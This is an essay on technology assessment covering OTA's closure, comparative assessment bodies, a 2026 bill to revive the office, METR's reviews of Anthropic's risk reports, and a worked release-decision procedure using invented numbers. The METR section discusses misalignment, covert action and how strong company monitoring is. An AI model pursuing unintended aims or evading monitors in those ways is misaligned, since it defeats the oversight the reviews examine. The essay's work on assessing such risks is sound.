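Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, a few months after Republicans won control of both chambers. People who followed the agency have given five main explanations.

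| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Budget politics | Congress was cutting its own spending, and OTA cost $21.3 million a year | A plan to keep most of the work for about $15 million also failed |
| Bias | Conservative critics had called its reports partisan since at least 1980 | The congressman who led the cut in the House called its staff "good, solid professionals", and some Republicans tried to save it |
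| Slowness | A former chairman of the House science committee recalled reports arriving well after decisions | OTA also gave briefings and testimony, and some reports influenced laws years later |
| Duplication | Supporters of the cut mainly argued that other agencies could do the same work | Congress later paid GAO to develop that ability |
| Too few users | Only committee chairs, the board and the director could start a study | OTA had more requests than it could accept |

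Later events give little support to the main public argument for closing OTA, which was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Congress's use of the National Academies rose briefly after the closure and then fell back to its earlier level. GAO did not publish a technology assessment until 2002 and had completed only 16 by 2019, when it was still planning to expand its technology team from 49 analysts to 140. If other agencies had already been doing OTA's work, Congress would have had little reason to ask GAO to learn it.

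Goldman blames OTA's closure on a lack of demand, because too few members of Congress ever used the office. OTA had a long queue of requests, but they came from a small group, and an agency with few users can be overworked and still have few defenders when its budget comes to a vote. The board's 12 voting members made up about 2% of Congress, and an ordinary member who wanted a study had to persuade a committee chair to ask for it. In 1995, 73 of the 230 House Republicans were in their first term and had never had a chance to use OTA.

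Budget politics and narrow use together seem to explain the closure. Members wanted to cut something, and most would not miss OTA. Its slow reports made it easier to do without. The charge of bias may better explain why the office stayed closed than why it closed, since a 2004 article in The New Atlantis called that charge the most significant reason Republicans opposed reviving the office.

### Seven institutional designs

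Other assessment bodies divide control differently. The table shows the Danish and Flemish bodies as they were before they lost their public funding.

| Body | Who commissions studies | Who pays | Who makes the main appointments | Who can hold back a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | Committee chairs, its board or its director | Congress, every year | A board with equal numbers from each party chose the director | The board |
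| GAO's technology team | Congress, mostly through committees | Congress, every year | The president appoints GAO's head for 15 years, with the Senate's approval | GAO decides, though a requester can delay release for up to 30 days |
| US National Academies | Federal agencies, sometimes on Congress's instructions | Usually the agency that wants the study | The Academies choose each committee | The Academies, after their own review |
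| German parliament's office | A parliamentary committee, on proposals from parties and other committees | Parliament, under a contract of several years | A research institute in Karlsruhe employs the staff | The committee, which accepts reports before publication |
| Dutch Rathenau Institute | Its own board | The education and science ministry | The minister appoints the board | Its own management and board |
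| Danish Board of Technology | Its own board | The government | The minister and outside organisations filled the board | Its own board |
| Flemish parliament's institute | Its own board | The Flemish Parliament | Parliament appointed politicians and experts to the board | Its own board |

Public participation and politicians' involvement were not enough to protect the funding of the Danish and Flemish technology assessment bodies. The Danish organisation's consensus conferences were famous abroad, but the government ended its grant in 2012, and it became a foundation that depends on money from individual projects. The Flemish institute had members of parliament on its board, but the Flemish Parliament closed it at the end of the same year.

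The four bodies that kept their public role are part of larger institutions or are large institutions themselves. GAO's team is part of an audit agency that Congress needs for other reasons, a big research institute runs the German office, and the Dutch institute is attached to the national academy of sciences. OTA and the Danish and Flemish bodies were more or less standalone, so politicians could close them without disrupting anything else. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but a new AI assessment office might last longer inside an existing institution.

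It would also have less freedom there. In *Building a 21st Century Congress*, Miesen and Manley (2021) urged Congress to consider giving GAO's technology team more autonomy and a governing body that included members of Congress. They also found that GAO ranked requests from individual members last and had not answered one in years. So the team serves about as narrow a group as OTA did, but GAO's audits protect the team from the consequences of doing so.

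### The bill to revive the office

On 29 October 2026, four House Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act (H.R. 10946). Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) quotes the lead sponsor, Mark Takano, as warning that Congress "cannot continue flying blind into the future".

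The office would have to answer questions within two weeks. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, research groups or industry could join its staff for up to a year, and it would coordinate with GAO and the Congressional Research Service to avoid repeating their work (Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). These provisions address the old complaints about slowness and duplication.

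A small staff would struggle to meet the two-week limit. If each of the 535 members of Congress asked one question a year, about 21 would arrive every two weeks. An office with 21 analysts could assign one to each question, but they would have no time for anything else. Two weeks would also be too short for OTA's outside reviews, so the office could label quick answers as unreviewed and reserve full review for a few longer studies.

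The bill does not specify a budget. Will reported that the most recent request for such an office was $6 million, the same amount the House approved in 2019 but the Senate did not. That was less than a fifth of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation. When Will wrote on 2 November, Congress had about two months left to pass the bill before it lapsed, and similar bills had failed to advance in earlier Congresses. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress could also reopen the old office by funding it and appointing a board.

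### Evidence inside the companies

Even a well-funded office would depend on AI companies for much of its evidence, as GAO did when it studied generative AI's energy use. The companies also employ many of the people who understand the newest models. METR, the non-profit that timed experienced programmers, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, with increasing access to the company's information.

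The reviews show that outsiders can catch errors in a company's assessment. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, citing a survey of how people used the model. In May METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and the wording of its questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Someone who read only the company's summary could not have noticed the miscount. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests.

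Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, dealt partly with misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

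The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Reading the internal version therefore changed their reasons for the verdict more than the verdict itself. Those reasons matter, since a model that is safe only because it lacks the ability to do harm gives little reassurance about a more capable successor.

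Readers still had to take much on trust. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on the internal report, so they could not check whether Anthropic had left anything out. Anthropic also had the right to block the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and METR did not change any conclusion at the company's request. But a right to block reviews can distort the public record even when each published review is honest. If an evaluator wrote ten reviews, four of them critical, and the company blocked three of the critical ones, the public would see seven reviews, only one of them critical.

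Anthropic has since given up that right for a team of six METR employees, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The team can use Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, but Anthropic can still require it to remove some sensitive findings (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, EconoTimes, 2026). METR can disclose any such removal and whether its findings depended on the removed material.

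In November, METR published two reviews based on greater access. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that could block criticism might have preferred to keep that disagreement private.

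The other review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore know that the evaluators saw more than before, but cannot check whether they interpreted it well.

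Greater access does not always have this effect. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that none of the removed information was important to its conclusions, except where the text noted it. That study addressed a different question, about AI agents used inside the companies. Readers may have to take more on trust when the evidence for a question also contains commercial secrets.

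### Whether METR is independent enough

Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argued that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

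METR's criticisms of Anthropic are evidence that these ties have not silenced it, but we can't tell from them whether a more distant reviewer would have been harsher. The objection about legal authority is stronger, because an evaluator that can lose its access has a reason to be cautious even if none of its employees has ties to the company.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the evidence itself should be public, so that other researchers can challenge it and develop better standards. Two accountants who check a company's books against established rules should get much the same result, but two careful evaluators of an AI company could disagree because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

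Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons not to publish everything. Some of the information could help malicious people, and some is commercially sensitive. Danger to the public is a good reason for secrecy, but commercial value is a weaker one when the public bears part of the risk. Both reasons can apply to the same information. For example, a method that speeds up AI research is valuable to a company and might be dangerous if everyone had it.

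Who decides what to withhold may matter more than the exact rule. OTA's board could withhold material for reasons such as national security, but its members were elected and came from both parties. Anthropic decides what METR must leave out of a report about Anthropic. A small committee of legislators or judges could instead read the disputed passages in private and rule on them. Companies would lose some control, but readers would know that someone without a stake in the company had seen the missing evidence.

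### Remedies and their costs

Legal powers would make an assessor's access harder to withdraw. OTA's law required federal agencies to give it information on request, and allowed its board to demand documents and testimony by majority vote. The board's 12 voting members were split evenly between the two parties, so a majority needed at least one vote from each. That rule would suit an AI assessor because it makes politically motivated demands difficult. But an assessor who relies on formal demands has to know what to ask for. METR's staff inside Anthropic may come across problems that no outsider would have thought to ask about. Voluntary access with legal powers in reserve would probably work better than either alone.

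It is easy to write rules against financial conflicts of interest. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. OTA's law went further and barred its director and deputy from any other job. Friendships, past jobs and hopes of future ones are harder to deal with, because the people who best understand frontier models often have all three. A very strict rule could leave an assessor with few people able to find mistakes. Under H.R. 10946, an engineer on leave from an AI company could explain how models are trained, and permanent staff with no such ties could write the answers about that company.

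Published dissents would help most where evidence is ambiguous and partly secret. If two teams with different backgrounds read the same evidence withheld from the public and reached the same conclusion, the public could have more confidence in it. If they disagreed, the public would learn that the evidence could support either view. Goldman thinks OTA earned trust partly by bringing together people who disagreed, but readers of its reports could not always tell who still disagreed at the end. However, publishing dissents also lets a company or a minister quote whichever one is convenient.

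Longer funding periods would protect an assessor from a single bad year. Suppose each budget vote carries a 3% chance of closing the office. With annual votes, the office would have about a 54% chance of surviving 20 years. With a vote every five years, it would have about an 89% chance, because it would face only four votes. This assumes that less frequent votes are no riskier. However, an office that doesn't have to worry about its next budget can ignore what legislators want to know. Giving every legislator the right to ask short questions would counter this and create the broad group of users that OTA lacked.

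Even when assessors have access, their reviews can lag months behind the models, and rapid updates would address that delay. METR's November review of automated research judged models from mid-July, almost four months earlier. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued for regular assessments of a whole company instead of one-off reviews of single models. Between these assessments, an assessor could publish short notes on which earlier conclusions still hold, starting with any that depend on the models' limited abilities.

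## A possible assessment procedure, worked through on one release decision

An assessor with secure funding and full access to a company would still need a method for turning evidence into advice. Each of the five approaches can supply part of that method. Suppose a developer has trained a much stronger model, and a public body must advise whether to release it widely now, release it to vetted users first, or hold it for 90 days. The model and all the numbers about it are invented.

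Governments already face such decisions. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model in stages, one approved customer at a time (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). OpenAI complied but did not want this to become the long-term default (RANE, 2026, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*). An executive order from the same month asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before "trusted partners" get them. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticised the order for having no public criteria for choosing those partners. The White House completed its testing framework in August but had still not published it by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Outsiders therefore cannot check how officials weigh a model's benefits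 against its dangers.

### Existing proposals

In 2024 NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, proposed a procedure for models whose weights anyone can download. The government would collect evidence, evaluate it and then act. It would consider intervening once the marginal risks "substantially outweigh the marginal benefit", as quoted in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *NTIA Report Reveals Support for Open AI Models*. The agency could not tell whether the marginal risks of open models exceeded their marginal benefits, and it advised against restrictions at that time.

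Two newer proposals address net benefit directly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) presents a prototype for outside reviewers, who check whether an AI system outperforms the status quo and other alternatives, including simple ones without AI. They also grade the evidence that its positive effects outweigh its negative ones. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* would call the use of an AI system net-positive only if its risk-adjusted value is positive compared with a credible baseline, it meets minimum standards on matters such as rights and safety, and gains elsewhere do not conceal severe or irreversible harm to any group.

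*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) derives a two-stage rule from an economic model. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system or must test it on a limited group of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to choose between wide release and withdrawal. In the model, developers are more optimistic about risks than the rest of society, and regulators cannot observe what developers believe. Under those conditions, the two-stage rule leads to the best outcome, but a tax on expected harm does not.

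Others have looked to drug regulation. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA Model* argued that AI policy has concentrated on risk and paid too little attention to whether systems work. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) argued that a simple copy of drug approval would suit frontier AI badly, partly because the product that needs approval is hard to define.

These proposals differ over who makes the final decision. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan for regulation could not block a release, while the government could under Anthropic's plan. The body in this example only advises. It would also be trying something new, since Ziosi and colleagues found that it remains largely untested whether standard decision methods suit frontier AI.

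### Setting up the decision

The body first writes down the choices that any claim of net benefit depends on. It is judging the release of one model, and its baseline is the developer's plan of wide release today. It counts effects on everyone in the world over ten years, but reports those on its own country separately. It measures effects in units of 1,000 years of healthy life.

Its staff then list what a 90-day hold would change and grade the evidence for each effect.

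| Effect of the hold | Invented size | Best available evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Later repairs to flawed software | −3 units | Experiments with this model |
| Later productivity gains | −5 units | Records from users of earlier models |
| Later medicines | −2 units | Forecasts |
| Lower chance of a severe harm | One-third less chance of losing 5,000 units | Scenarios and expert judgement |

The hold reduces benefits by 10 units in total. The severe harm could be an engineered epidemic that kills 125,000 people, each of whom would have had 40 more healthy years. The figure for this harm is by far the largest in the table and has some of the weakest evidence. Staff would describe in words any effects that have no price, such as the power officials gain when they decide who may use a model.

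More familiar harms, such as cybercrime, are easier to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks a year by their chance of success and the harm from each success, then subtracts the harm that would occur without AI. It scales the result by the model's exposure to misuse. If a public release would add $100 million of harm a year and vetting cut exposure by 90%, a vetted release would add $10 million.

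Anterola and colleagues calculated, using their own illustrative inputs, that exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its public level to keep the added harm from one recent model below $1 billion a year. The inputs are too uncertain for that figure to be reliable, but the calculation shows what a regulator should ask about a vetting scheme, such as how many unsuitable applicants get through and how often accounts are stolen.

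### The probability at which the advice changes

When agencies cannot quantify a rule's benefits, Sunstein suggests asking how high the benefits would have to be to justify it. The same break-even method works when the unknown is a probability. Let p be the chance that immediate wide release leads to the severe harm. Holding the model is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it delays:

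p × 1/3 × 5,000 > 10

The two sides are equal when p is 0.6%. An optimist who puts the chance at 0.1% expects the hold to prevent 1.7 units of harm at a loss of 10, and advises release. A pessimist who puts it at 5% expects the hold to prevent 83, and advises delay. They can agree on every other number and still give opposite advice, so the body should publish both probabilities next to the 0.6% threshold.

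The 0.6% threshold comes from comparing only two of the three options. Suppose giving the model only to vetted users for the first 90 days loses 4 units of benefit and cuts the chance of the severe harm by a fifth. The next table adds the benefit each option loses through delay to its expected harm.

| Option | Invented loss if p is 0.1% | If p is 0.6% | If p is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release widely now | 5 | 30 | 250 |
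| Vetted users first | 8 | 28 | 204 |
| Hold for 90 days | 13 | 30 | 177 |

Vetted release is now the best option when the chance is between 0.4% and 0.9%. A body that compared only wide release and a hold would have missed this.

At 5%, even the best of the three options has an expected loss of 177 units. If the model's benefits over ten years were worth less than that, never releasing it would be better. Nobody asked the body about that option, but its report should mention it.

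### What vetted users do with a head start

The estimate for vetted release depends on whether early users can protect everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a race between people who repair software and people who attack it. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a repair, test it, distribute it and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only one working exploit. In the model, giving both sides a stronger AI system at the same time did not help the defenders, but giving it to the defenders first did. In practice, Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in Firefox before that system's public release.

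The head start has to be long enough for defenders to finish their work before the public release and before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). In Commey's main example, sophisticated attackers need about a year on average to find a substitute. With a 90-day head start, a defender who needs 60 days on average would then have about a 71% chance of finishing in time, and one who needs 180 days would have about a 35% chance.

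Commey compared four release policies and found that each was best under some assumptions. The best policy may also depend on the danger. Ninety days might be enough to repair a browser, but it is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine. If the body were mainly worried about an engineered epidemic, it should assume that vetted release offers less protection than it would against cyberattacks.

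### Evidence that could narrow the disagreement

The optimist and the pessimist can find out where they disagree by breaking their estimates into steps. Each percentage below assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Optimist's invented estimate | Pessimist's invented estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The model can give an attacker crucial help | 10% | 50% |
| Someone makes a serious attempt with it | 10% | 20% |
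| Defences fail | 10% | 50% |
| All three, leading to severe harm | 0.1% | 5% |

A trial could test whether the model gives crucial help. If the results convinced both assessors that it does, their estimates of the probability of severe harm would rise to 1% and 10%, and both would advise holding the model. If the results convinced them that the chance of crucial help was only 2%, their estimates would fall to 0.02% and 0.2%, and both would advise wide release. In either case they would agree on what to do, even though their estimates would still differ tenfold.

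The biology trial described earlier lasted eight weeks, so a similar one could just fit into the 90 days if the researchers reported quickly. But so few of its participants succeeded that it settled little, and a new trial could have the same problem. Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage rule would also gather evidence from a limited release. That should reveal more about accidents than about deliberate misuse, because vetted users are unlikely to attempt an attack.

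### If the delay removes more or less of the risk

The one-third reduction is as uncertain as the probability. If the hold removes a share r of the risk, the break-even probability is 10 / (5,000 × r), or 0.2% divided by r.

| Share of the risk that the hold removes | Chance of severe harm at which holding and wide release are equal |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4% |
| 10% | 2% |
| One-third | 0.6% |
| Half | 0.4% |
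| All of it | 0.2% |

The optimist should advise release even if the hold would remove all the risk, because 0.1% is below every threshold in the table. The pessimist should prefer a hold to wide release if the hold removes more than 4% of the risk. Better evidence about the delay is therefore unlikely to lead these two to agree. It would matter more to someone who put the chance at 0.5%, for whom a hold is better than wide release only if it removes more than 40% of the risk.

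Researchers have little data for choosing r. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a 12-month pause in development would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. An equally effective pause would cut a 5% chance to 1.9%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts from the same figures but subtracts the danger that people face while the developer is learning. Its formula implies that a three-month pause would remove about 22% of a small risk, which would move the break-even point in this example to 0.9%. The 22% follows from the assumption about 12 months, so it isn't independent support for any value of r. Holding back a finished model may also teach people more or less than pausing development would.

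Competitors could reduce r further. If another company released an equally capable model after 30 days, attackers could use that one for the rest of the hold.

### Who gains, who loses and what the citizens decide

A national body that reports only the totals can hide a conflict between countries. Suppose the country that hosts the developer would bear 6 of the 10 units of delayed benefit but only 1,000 of the 5,000 units of severe harm. For its residents, a hold breaks even at a 1.8% chance of the harm. For everyone else, who would bear the other 4 units of delayed benefit and 4,000 units of harm, it breaks even at 0.3%. If the chance is 1%, residents of the host country would do better with wide release, while people abroad would do better with a hold.

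*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* includes a test for severe harm to any group, which would draw attention to the people abroad. The body would still have to decide how likely a harm must be before a release fails the test, since almost any powerful model has some chance of severely harming someone.

A citizens' panel could decide how much weight to give people abroad, and how bad the severe harm is compared with a delay to the benefits. Its members would not estimate the probability. If they thought an epidemic was twice as bad as the deaths alone suggest, perhaps because of the fear and disorder it would cause, the 5,000 units would become 10,000 and the 0.6% threshold would fall to 0.3%. Panels take months to organise, so the body should ask one for these weights every year, before any model is awaiting a release decision. Setting the weights in advance would also make it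 harder for a developer or minister to influence them to suit a particular release.

### Advice and dissents

Assessors who agreed on all the numbers could still disagree about which approach to follow. Suppose they all put the chance of severe harm at 0.3% and valued the harm at 5,000 units. The expected loss would be 15 units for wide release, 16 for vetted release and 20 for a hold. An economist would recommend wide release because it has the lowest expected loss. A supporter of precaution might prefer vetted release because it lowers the chance of irreversible harm and adds only one unit of expected loss. If the citizens had doubled the weight on the harm, vetted release would have the lowest expected loss.

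Members of an international scientific panel might object to publishing "0.3%" and instead give a range with a statement of confidence. OTA's analysts would have set out the three options without recommending one, as Miesen and Manley also advise.

The body could respect most of these views by giving conditional advice. Using the original weights, it would recommend wide release if the minister believes the chance is below 0.4%, vetted release if the minister puts it between 0.4% and 0.9%, and a hold if higher. Each assessor would sign a short statement giving their own probability, their reasons and the finding that would change their mind. Someone who rejects the whole calculation could explain why and state what they would do instead. The minister would still have to choose, and could not present the choice as purely scientific.

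### Predictions that others can score

Before the decision takes effect, each assessor publicly registers dated predictions, with a probability for each. Reviewers can later grade them with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each prediction, they subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the stated probability and square the result. The score is the average of these squares across all predictions. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

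| Invented prediction | Optimist | Pessimist | Outcome | Optimist's score | Pessimist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within a year, criminals use the model in an attack costing over $100 million | 10% | 40% | No | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Within 30 days, outside testers get past its safeguards | 30% | 80% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.04 |

The optimist's average is 0.25 and the pessimist's is 0.10, so the pessimist did better overall despite being further from the outcome on the first prediction. Two predictions are far too few to show who is the better forecaster, but dozens over several releases could. Assessors also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. An assessor who believes an event has a 10% chance should expect a score of 0.09 for writing 10%, and a worse score, 0.10, for writing zero.

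Scoring predictions of the severe harm itself is not very useful, because if the harm does not happen, the optimist's 0.1% and the pessimist's 5% both earn almost perfect scores. Even if every release carried the same independent risk, it would take 59 releases without a severe harm to reject the 5% estimate at 95% confidence. Assessors should therefore focus on events that will soon have a clear result and that affect one of the steps to the harm, such as whether safeguards fail. They should also state which option each prediction assumes, because nobody can score a prediction about wide release if the government holds the model.

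The report should also give a date for the next assessment and state what happens if the body misses it. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan for American regulation, emergency orders against a developer would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. A 90-day hold could likewise end automatically unless the body published new reasons to continue it. A supporter of strict precaution would instead want the hold to continue until the developer showed that the model was safe. The government should choose between these rules before the hold begins.

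Reassessment may also show that a single 90-day hold is too short for the pessimist. If the only alternative is wide release and each hold removes a third of the remaining risk, the pessimist should want six consecutive holds, or about 18 months, to bring the chance of severe harm below 0.6%. The pessimist should tell the minister this at the start.

### What the procedure cannot settle

The assessors may never agree on the probability of an unprecedented event. Trials can test some of the steps that lead to it, and separate teams can write scenarios and estimate their likelihood, as Carpenter and colleagues proposed. But if the optimist puts the probability of a harm that neither can test at 0.1% and the pessimist puts it at 5%, the average is about 2.6%, which neither believes. Using that average would favour a hold without giving any reason to think the pessimist is closer to the truth.

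The advice also can't serve as a verdict on AI as a whole. The calculation compares releasing one model now with releasing it later or to fewer people, so most of the model's benefits appear under every option and cancel out. Someone who thinks frontier AI has done more harm than good could still support this release if the model mainly helped to repair software, and someone who thinks AI has been hugely beneficial could support a hold.

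Adding up many such decisions also would not show whether frontier AI is net beneficial. Each decision takes the models already in use as its baseline, so the loss of entry-level jobs, for example, could look small every time.
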